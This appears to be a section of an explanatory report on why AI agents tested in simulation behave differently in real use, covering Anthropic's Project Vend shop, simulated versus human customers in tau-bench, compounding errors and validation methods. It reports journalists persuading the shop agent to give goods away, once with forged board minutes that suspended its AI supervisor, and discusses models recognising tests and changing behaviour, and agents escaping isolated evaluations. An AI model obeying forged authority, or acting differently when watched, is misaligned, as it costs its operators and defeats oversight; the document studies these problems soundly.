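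Other failures arose in conversation. One person offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist. Customers also persuaded it to give them discount codes, and others then used those codes to negotiate lower prices. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when almost all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

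On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which someone explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the confusion, but notes that the model had been deceived in some ways, for instance by being told it was using email when it was using Slack. A pilot with fewer such deceptions might therefore not have produced the same episode.

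After this first phase, Andon Labs gave Claudius better tools, and Anthropic reported that these made it more reliable. Claudius also had an AI supervisor by the time the experiment moved to *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. Nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel, and twice they persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero. According to PYMNTS, the first time they convinced it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they showed it fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended the supervisor's authority. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

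The supervisor was a sensible safeguard against a shopkeeper that gives in too easily, but it also gave the journalists another target. Customers who could only choose whether to buy would never have found this weakness.

Comparing the two shops cannot show whether the improved version was better at running a business, because the newsroom had different customers, who may have wanted a good story more than a cheap snack. The loss also depended on what customers asked for, since giving away a games console costs far more than giving away crisps.

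Profits in Vending-Bench and in the office shop are not directly comparable either, because the products, suppliers and customers were different. Project Vend also had only one shopkeeper, so it is not a real-world counterpart to Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents compete for customers. Sonnet 3.7 dates from February 2025 and Anthropic has replaced it several times, so its errors with stock and prices may no longer be typical. Newer models need a test with customers who can argue, because a higher score against a formula that calculates sales would not show that they are harder to persuade.

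### Simulated customers and real people

Many tests of customer-service agents include a customer who talks, usually played by a language model. In tau-bench, a widely used test, the model playing the customer receives instructions such as "return the air purifier". The agent has to follow company policy and make the right changes in a database of orders or flights. Software marks the task as a success if the final database matches the expected one and, where the task requires it, the agent has given the customer the right information.

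Two studies from 2026 put people in the customer's place and kept the agent and the tasks the same:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent under test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks | 165, for a shop and an airline | 18, for a shop |
| Success with people in the United States | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| Success with simulated customers | Up to 77.8% | 50% |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 models playing the customer. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. The largest difference was about 14 percentage points, with a model that gave the agent a success rate of 77.8%. The result for people comes from 495 conversations, three per task, and has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference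 of that size. But 77.8% is the highest of the 31 results, and a typical simulated customer was closer to the human figure.

By contrast, the agent did worse with four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. One of the models sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

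### Why a small average gap can mislead

The 50% in the table results from how Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose their tasks in *Lost in Simulation*. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). These rates average 50%, less than 5 points above the result with Americans.

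The errors at individual levels were much larger. On the tasks that had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues therefore measured the average size of the error, whichever way it went:

calibration error = sum over difficulty levels of (share of human conversations at that level × |success with people − success in simulation|)

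The error is 30.8 and 21.0 points at the two levels just mentioned, an average of 25.9. Across all six levels, the average error is 15.1 points, three times the difference between the overall averages. That difference is smaller because tasks that were easier with people partly cancelled out tasks that were harder.

Part of the surprise on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers selected them. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing it in all five runs, so agents would occasionally have completed some of the tasks marked 0% if the researchers had repeated the simulation. This selection effect cannot easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%. Simulated success averaged about 68% across all the shop's tasks, so repeated runs of the 60% tasks would more likely raise their rate than lower it.

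The choice of simulated customer also affects the measured success rate. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and measured a success rate of 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Someone who tested two agents with different simulated customers could mistake a 9-point gap like this for a difference between the agents.

### Polite customers who answer in full

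In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The simulated customer, running on GPT-4o, gave its name and postcode in a complete sentence, volunteered that it did not have the order number, and finished in three turns. A person playing the same customer typed only a name and postcode. The first attempt to identify the customer failed, the person was unsure which order it was, and the conversation took eight turns.

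Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern across their conversations:

| Share of customers' messages that | GPT-4o as customer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Contain three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Suggest a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues counted these behaviours by searching for words and patterns, so the percentages are approximate. A message containing "instead", for example, could count as a change of approach even if the agent had made no mistake. The finding about politeness is better supported, because Seshadri and colleagues also found about twice as many polite messages from simulated customers as from people.

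The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers and 62.2% of those with people, for example when the customer misunderstood the instructions or carried out only part of them. A company that studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's database commands when many real customers needed clearer questions.

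Simulation can also hide differences between groups of customers. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of White participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants. The agent's success rates with young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

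Instructing a simulated customer to be less cooperative can make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The model became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did and showed no more emotion than before. On 50 tasks, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its calibration error rose from 18 points to 29.

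### What counts as a successful conversation

All these success rates come from software that checks the result. Zhou and colleagues also asked the people playing customers whether the agent had completed the task. They said yes in 70.6% of the conversations the software had marked as failures. Of those it had marked as successes, they called 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. So they were about as likely to report success when the software had recorded a failure as when it had recorded a success.

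The software may fail an agent that finds an acceptable solution the test's designers did not expect. A customer may be satisfied only because they haven't noticed that the agent changed the wrong order. The participants were acting out instructions and had no real order at stake, so they had less reason to check. The 14-point gap is therefore a gap in the official score, and the gap in satisfaction among real customers could be larger or smaller.

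Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to judge the conversations. It rated the agent much more humanlike than people did and was more willing to use it again, but was slightly less likely to say the task had succeeded. Replacing the human judge therefore introduces a second discrepancy with the human results, separate from the one caused by replacing the human customer.

Each study tested people with only one agent, so the results show that simulated customers can give the wrong success rate, but not whether they would rank several agents in the wrong order. A company could still use simulated customers to pick the best agent if they raised every agent's success rate by 10 points, but it might pick the wrong one if they raised some agents' rates more than others. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people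 to see whether the ranking holds.

### How the gaps compare

The three cases went wrong in different ways:

| Case | Size of the effect | Direction | Failures that reality added | Other differences between simulation and reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing traffic on Interstate 24 | Uncertain, and possibly larger near the controlled cars than in the simulated bottleneck | Same | None clearly established | Traffic conditions, number of lanes and which vehicles the result covers |
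| Running a shop | No matched figures | Unknown | Discounts won by persuasion and forged documents | Products, suppliers, customers and length of the trial |
| Customer service with GPT-5.2 | Up to 14 points lower with people | Most simulated customers were too easy | Short answers, missing details and more blame | Few, but people were playing a role |
| Customer service with GPT-4o | About 5 points lower with Americans | Lower overall, but higher on the hardest tasks | More misunderstandings by customers | Few, but researchers selected the tasks by their simulated results |

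Within each row, the customer-service studies give the cleanest comparison, because people replaced the simulated customer while the agent, tasks and scoring stayed the same. The two studies are less directly comparable with each other, because they used different tasks and GPT-5.2 is a much newer model than GPT-4o. The larger gap with GPT-5.2 therefore does not show that simulated customers have become less realistic.

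The traffic simulator had an advantage over the other two because its designers could build it from recordings of the same highway. The drivers' actions were also limited to speeding up, slowing down or changing lanes, whereas Claudius's customers could say anything, including things its designers had not thought to simulate. The Project Swap replays do not belong in this comparison, because they only varied the agents within a simulation.

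## Why results change outside the simulation, and what reduces the change

Some of the gaps between simulation and reality in traffic, shopkeeping and customer service had causes specific to each case. Other causes affect almost any simulation of interacting agents. The first is that small errors accumulate over a run.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a simulation and the real world start in the same state and share their luck, so that the same random draws feed both. As long as the two have agreed so far, the simulation's next step differs from the real one with probability at most e. The probability that they still agree is then at least 1 − e after one step, (1 − e)² after two and (1 − e)^T after T steps. The probability that a whole run differs from reality somewhere is therefore at most

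1 − (1 − e)^T

| Largest error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

The same limit applies to any result of the run. If 20% of simulated runs end in high prices and the limit is 63%, the real share could be from 0% to 83%. A simulation can make at most one error in about 2,000 steps to keep the limit at 5% over 100 steps.

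The true difference may be much smaller than this upper bound, because most steps may be more accurate than the worst one, and a run can differ in its details yet reach the same result. In the Q-learning experiments, prices usually returned to their old level within seven periods of a forced cut, so an error of that kind would have had little lasting effect. Errors in conversations may last longer, because a false remark can enter other agents' memories.

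The per-step error e also includes mistakes in simulating the other agents, because they are part of the tested agent's environment and their choices help determine what it observes next. Even if a market simulator keeps accurate accounts, it is wrong whenever its simulated seller refuses a discount that a real seller would have given. If ten simulated participants each act wrongly in 0.1% of steps, independently of one another, about 1% of steps contain an error, and the limit over 100 steps is again 63%.

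Current simulations of people are far less accurate than that. In the live-streaming study by Xu and colleagues, one of the best unmodified models matched 54% of viewers' actual actions. If every mismatch were an error, the limit would pass 99% within eight steps. Some mismatches are due to chance, since a viewer might have acted differently on another evening, but at such rates the limit is still too high to be useful, so researchers have to compare the simulation's results with real ones.

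### Markets that respond to the agents

A simulation that is accurate at release can become less accurate as people and firms respond to the agents. In Huang and Xiao's simulated car-rental market, a test with fixed sellers would have overstated users' savings by more than half.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models of government policy based on past data can fail because people may behave differently under a new policy. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, relay a related criticism of simulated societies. Starlings flock without knowing it, but people notice social patterns, name them and build institutions around them. For instance, if shopkeepers learn that agents favour the first offer, they may buy faster software, and customers may start telling their agents to wait.

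Designers can let simulated sellers learn, as Huang and Xiao did, but those sellers can only use tactics that the simulation permits. A longer pilot gives real sellers time to find other tactics, although few will put effort into exploiting a market that closes in a month.

### One model behind every agent

Many simulations run all their agents on one language model, which reduces the variety of behaviour. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two players each pick a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. A player who picks one less than the opponent gets 20 extra points. Language models in a 2024 experiment almost always picked 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. An agent that had practised against those models would learn to pick 18 or 19. It would earn the bonus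 much less often against people, because half of them pick 17 or less.

Giving the agents different personas may not restore the variety. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulated social network, a classifier could identify an agent's model from its wording with 92% accuracy, but its persona with only 33% accuracy. The personas did have some influence, since 33% is about 14 times better than guessing.

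Shared habits matter because they lead agents to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of misjudging a new kind of offer. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that more than 20 of them will misjudge it is less than 1 in 1,000. If they all run on one model and make the same mistake, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will misjudge it. The average number of mistakes is 10 in both cases, so a tester who looked only at the average would miss the difference.

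Using a mix of models makes a simulation more realistic only if firms in the real market also use different models. If most firms buy from the same provider, a simulation with varied models will underestimate how often their agents fail together.

### Short runs and replaced models

Short runs miss slow changes, although they accumulate less error. In Regmi and colleagues' simulated town, the ranking of agents by wealth barely changed in two weeks but changed substantially over 26 weeks. At the German petrol stations, the clearest rise in margins came more than a year after both rivals had adopted pricing software. A tester can use many short simulations to measure frequent events and a few long ones to look for slow trends, without relying on the long ones for exact figures.

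Developers also replace models, sometimes within weeks of a test. An experiment by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, shows how much can change with the model. They paired agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The agents had the same persona, written either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list. The choice of format changed the rate of cooperation by these amounts:

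| Model | Difference between formats, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | About 1 |

A firm that tested its prompts with DeepSeek might conclude that prompt format didn't matter. If it then switched to GPT-5.2, a seemingly cosmetic edit could make cooperative agents uncooperative. A firm that changes models therefore needs to retest its prompts as well as the agents' average performance.

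### When a model recognises a test

Test recognition is a model's inference that it is being evaluated. If this changes the model's behavior, a simulation that is accurate in every other respect can still mispredict how the model will behave in deployment.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The score was the probability that a model would rate a random test record as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

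These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, which may differ from what they consider while working. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognise a test without saying so.

Searching agents' output for words that suggest they suspect a test is a weak check. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes such a search across 1,680 agent runs. Most of the matches were ordinary task language, such as references to simulated services, and the search could not cover encrypted reasoning. In most of the clear cases of recognition, the agent refused or acted safely, but that doesn't establish that recognition caused the behavior.

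Experiments that add or remove a model's reasoning that it is being tested give mixed results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that inserting or deleting such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites another experiment, in which Kimi K2.5 refused more requests on a safety test because it had stated that it was being tested. The effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so testers cannot correct for it with one standard adjustment.

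All of these measurements are of single models, and the risk of recognition could be greater in a group. If each of ten agents has an independent 10% chance of recognising a test, at least one will do so in about 65% of runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If that agent writes its suspicion in a shared channel, the other nine will read it. The group might then cooperate more than it would in a real market, or take more risks because nothing seems to be at stake.

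Making a simulation look more like real use may reduce the change in results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports a study of 37 open-weight models in which their ability to detect that they were being tested largely followed the format of the test. Designers could replace tidy instructions and round prices with material from a pilot, then check whether the agents' behaviour changes. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends narrowing a safety claim when behaviour differs between test-like and realistic conditions. For example, if pricing agents colluded in 10% of obviously artificial runs and 30% of realistic ones, the 10% would be a poor estimate of how often they would collude in a real shop.

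### Checking the code, then fitting the data

Validation means checking a simulation against evidence not used to build it. Before that, testers need to make sure the software does what its designers intended. Larooij and Törnberg report that researchers could almost never reproduce earlier agent-based models, which used simple rules instead of language models, and that some published findings turned out to be the result of software bugs.

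Scripted agents with known results can expose such bugs. In the pricing market used by Fish and colleagues, two scripts that always charge 1.47 should each earn about 22 per round. In a simulated town, the total money held by residents, businesses and the outside world should be the same before and after every purchase. In 2026, agents in supposedly isolated evaluations exchanged messages and reached real systems, so isolation also needs to be checked.

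The next step is to calibrate the simulation against known data, such as the average number of offers a customer reads. With language models, this often means only rewriting prompts until the agents seem believable. Even a close fit is weak evidence that the simulation works like the real system, because different mechanisms can produce the same figure.

Suppose a market has three sellers, and the first to reply wins 70% of sales. Two simulations could fit that figure:

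- In one, 55% of customers' agents always take the first offer and the rest choose at random. The first seller's share is 55% plus a third of 45%, or 70%.
- In the other, every agent waits and picks the cheapest offer, and the fastest seller happens to be the cheapest 70% of the time.

If the market shuffled the offers before delivering them, the first offer to arrive would still win 70% of sales in one simulation but only a third in the other. The original data fit both mechanisms, so the researchers need a new observation to tell them apart.

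### Predicting data the simulation has not seen

Researchers usually hold some data back during calibration and see whether the simulation predicts it. With language models, they also have to consider what was in the model's training data. Larooij and Törnberg warn in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that a model may seem to predict a well-known social pattern when it is only repeating published research.

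Anthis and colleagues cite a more demanding test by Hewitt and colleagues (2024), which covered 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 predicted how much each experimental treatment would change people's answers. After an adjustment for measurement error, the correlation between its predictions and the actual effects was 0.91, compared with 0.84 for predictions by ordinary people. Hewitt and colleagues did not report how GPT-4 performed on the effects that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

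Accurate predictions of survey answers are also weak evidence that a simulation will predict how agents interact in a market. A wrong prediction about one agent in a market changes the offers and messages that all the others receive, whereas survey participants answer alone, so an error about one doesn't affect the rest.

Researchers can rule out leaked results and adjustments made to fit the data by publishing a prediction before the data exist. Anthis and colleagues recommend this and suggest recording experts' forecasts at the same time, but they had not yet seen it done in a simulation study.

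### Changing the wording, the model and the rules

A simulation's conclusion should also hold when details that ought not to matter are changed. In the study by Ye and colleagues, some agents played against a program that always cooperated. An agent earned 3 points in a round for cooperating with the program and 5 for betraying it. GPT-5.2 agents whose persona was laid out as a table earned 2 points more per round than those whose persona was a paragraph. Since 2 points is the full difference between betraying and cooperating, the agents with tables must have betrayed the program nearly every time and those with paragraphs almost never. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game made little difference.

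The researchers separate such cosmetic changes from changes to the situation itself. They also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When the starting network connected like-minded agents slightly more often, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46% to 54%. This limits the conclusion to networks of a certain kind, but it doesn't make the simulation unreliable, because real networks differ in the same way. If replacing a paragraph with a table had reversed the result, the researchers would have had to treat the result as a product of the software.

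Testing many variations is expensive. In an example from Larooij and Törnberg, one run takes 100,000 calls to a model and costs $5 at the June 2025 price of OpenAI's cheapest model. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats of every combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With the larger GPT-4.1, a run costs $100 and the whole set $100,000. (The paper says half a million dollars, which doesn't match its own figures.)

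Ye and colleagues answer the objection that testing costs too much by matching the amount of testing to the kind of claim. Someone looking for ideas only needs to show that a result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. Someone explaining why a result occurs has to vary the parts of the simulation that the explanation depends on. Advice to a government or a platform needs the strictest checks, because people may take the simulated effect as a forecast.

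### Comparing it with a simpler model

A simulation built on language models should also predict better than something cheaper. The alternative could be a rule such as "buy the cheapest suitable item", a conventional model with a few equations, or a forecast by people who know the market. One measure of the improvement is

skill = 1 − (simulation's average error / simpler model's average error)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement over the simpler model, and a negative score means the simpler model did better. Both models need to predict the same real data. In the car-rental study, the rule-based forecast and the language-model market gave different predictions of what renters without assistants would pay, but without real rental data nobody can tell which was closer. Larooij and Törnberg make a similar point about studies that validate one simulation against another,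 since how much agreement shows depends on how accurate the older model is.

A simpler model is also easier to understand. If three equations reproduce a price war, a researcher can change each one and see which one causes it. A language model with billions of parameters may produce the same price war for reasons nobody can trace.

### Is an unvalidated simulation worth running?

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies, including Smallville, that used interacting language-model agents to simulate human social behaviour. They asked whether each study had checked the mechanism it claimed to explain, used evidence from real people, and repeated its runs. Roughly half included some objective comparison with outside data. Subjective judgements, such as whether the agents seemed believable, were the main form of validation in 22 studies and the only form in 15. Most studies drew their conclusions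 from a single run.

Even the objective comparisons often tested the wrong thing. For example, researchers might simulate how a recommender system affects arguments and check whether the posts read like real ones, although the conclusion depends on who replies to whom. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these simulations currently seem unable to contribute theory or empirical findings to social science. They searched for studies in March 2025, and one person classified them all, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

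Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic and consider simulations of human research subjects good enough for pilot studies and exploration, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. They list five obstacles to wider use, all of which they regard as solvable: too little variety, inaccurate portrayals of social groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers produced by unhumanlike means, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. Their paper mainly concerns simulated individuals. It first appeared in the same month as the review, so neither is a reply to the other.

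Other researchers take positions in between. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025) discuss both their worries and possible productive uses. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) treats the method's value as an open question.

The disagreement is partly about how people use a simulation's warnings. Suppose only one in five warnings is real. A company that checks each one in a small pilot may still find problems it would otherwise have missed, but a regulator that acts on the warnings without checking them will be wrong four times out of five. The case for using simulations to explore therefore depends on someone checking the warnings, and a review of published simulations can't show how often that happens.

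The criticism applies only partly to simulations of AI agents. The review left out studies that did not try to reproduce human behaviour, so it would not cover a platform like Magentic Marketplace. If the agent that buys dinner in the simulation is the same program that will buy dinner after deployment, nobody needs to show that it resembles a person. The simulated customers and restaurant owners still stand in for people, so claims about how those people would behave need the evidence the review found missing.

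### Taking one claim from simulation to pilot

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe a useful way to test a specific claim. Their software simulates office work in which several agents can each pay compensation to the same customer. If five agents may each pay up to $30, together they can pay $150 and exceed the company's limit of $100 per customer without any agent breaking its own rule. The task still looks complete, so the testers define the failure in advance, record each payment, vary the conditions and repeat the test after a fix.

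The same pattern works for the claim that agents favour the first offer. The figures below are invented, apart from the calculations of sample size:

1. Define the claim and what would count against it. Three offers reach a customer's agent one at a time, in random order. An agent with no preference for the first would choose it in a third of purchases, however much the offers differ in quality. The claim fails if the share stays close to a third.

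2. Check the software with a scripted buyer that waits for all three offers and picks the cheapest. The first offer should win about a third of the time. If it wins more often, the shuffling is faulty.

3. Run enough separate purchases. If the true share is 45%, the tester needs about 130 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from a third at the 5% significance level. Each should take place in a fresh copy of the market, so that one purchase can't influence the next.

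4. Deliver all three offers together in another set of runs, to find out whether the preference comes from the way the market delivers them.

5. Repeat the test with three wordings of the instructions and four models. The 12 combinations take about 1,600 purchases. If the preference appears with only two of the models, the claim should name them. If it comes and goes with the wording, the tester can't yet make a general claim about either model.

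6. Write down a prediction for the pilot. The simulation predicts that first offers will win 60% of sales, and the simple rule of buying the cheapest suitable item predicts 33%.

7. Run the pilot with real customers and a spending cap. The software holds each set of offers for a few seconds and releases them in random order. Afterwards, customers see all three and say which they would have chosen, so the tester can tell whether taking the first offer cost them anything.

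8. Compare the result with both predictions. If first offers win 48% of sales, the simulation was wrong by 12 points and the rule by 15, so the simulation's skill is 1 − 12/15, or 0.2. The pilot supports the claim that agents favour the first offer but not the figure of 60%.

9. Keep measuring as the service expands in stages. The tester repeats the third, fourth and fifth steps whenever the provider changes the model, and watches how quickly sellers reply. If typical reply times fall from 30 seconds to one, sellers have probably noticed the preference, and the pilot's figures describe a market that no longer exists.
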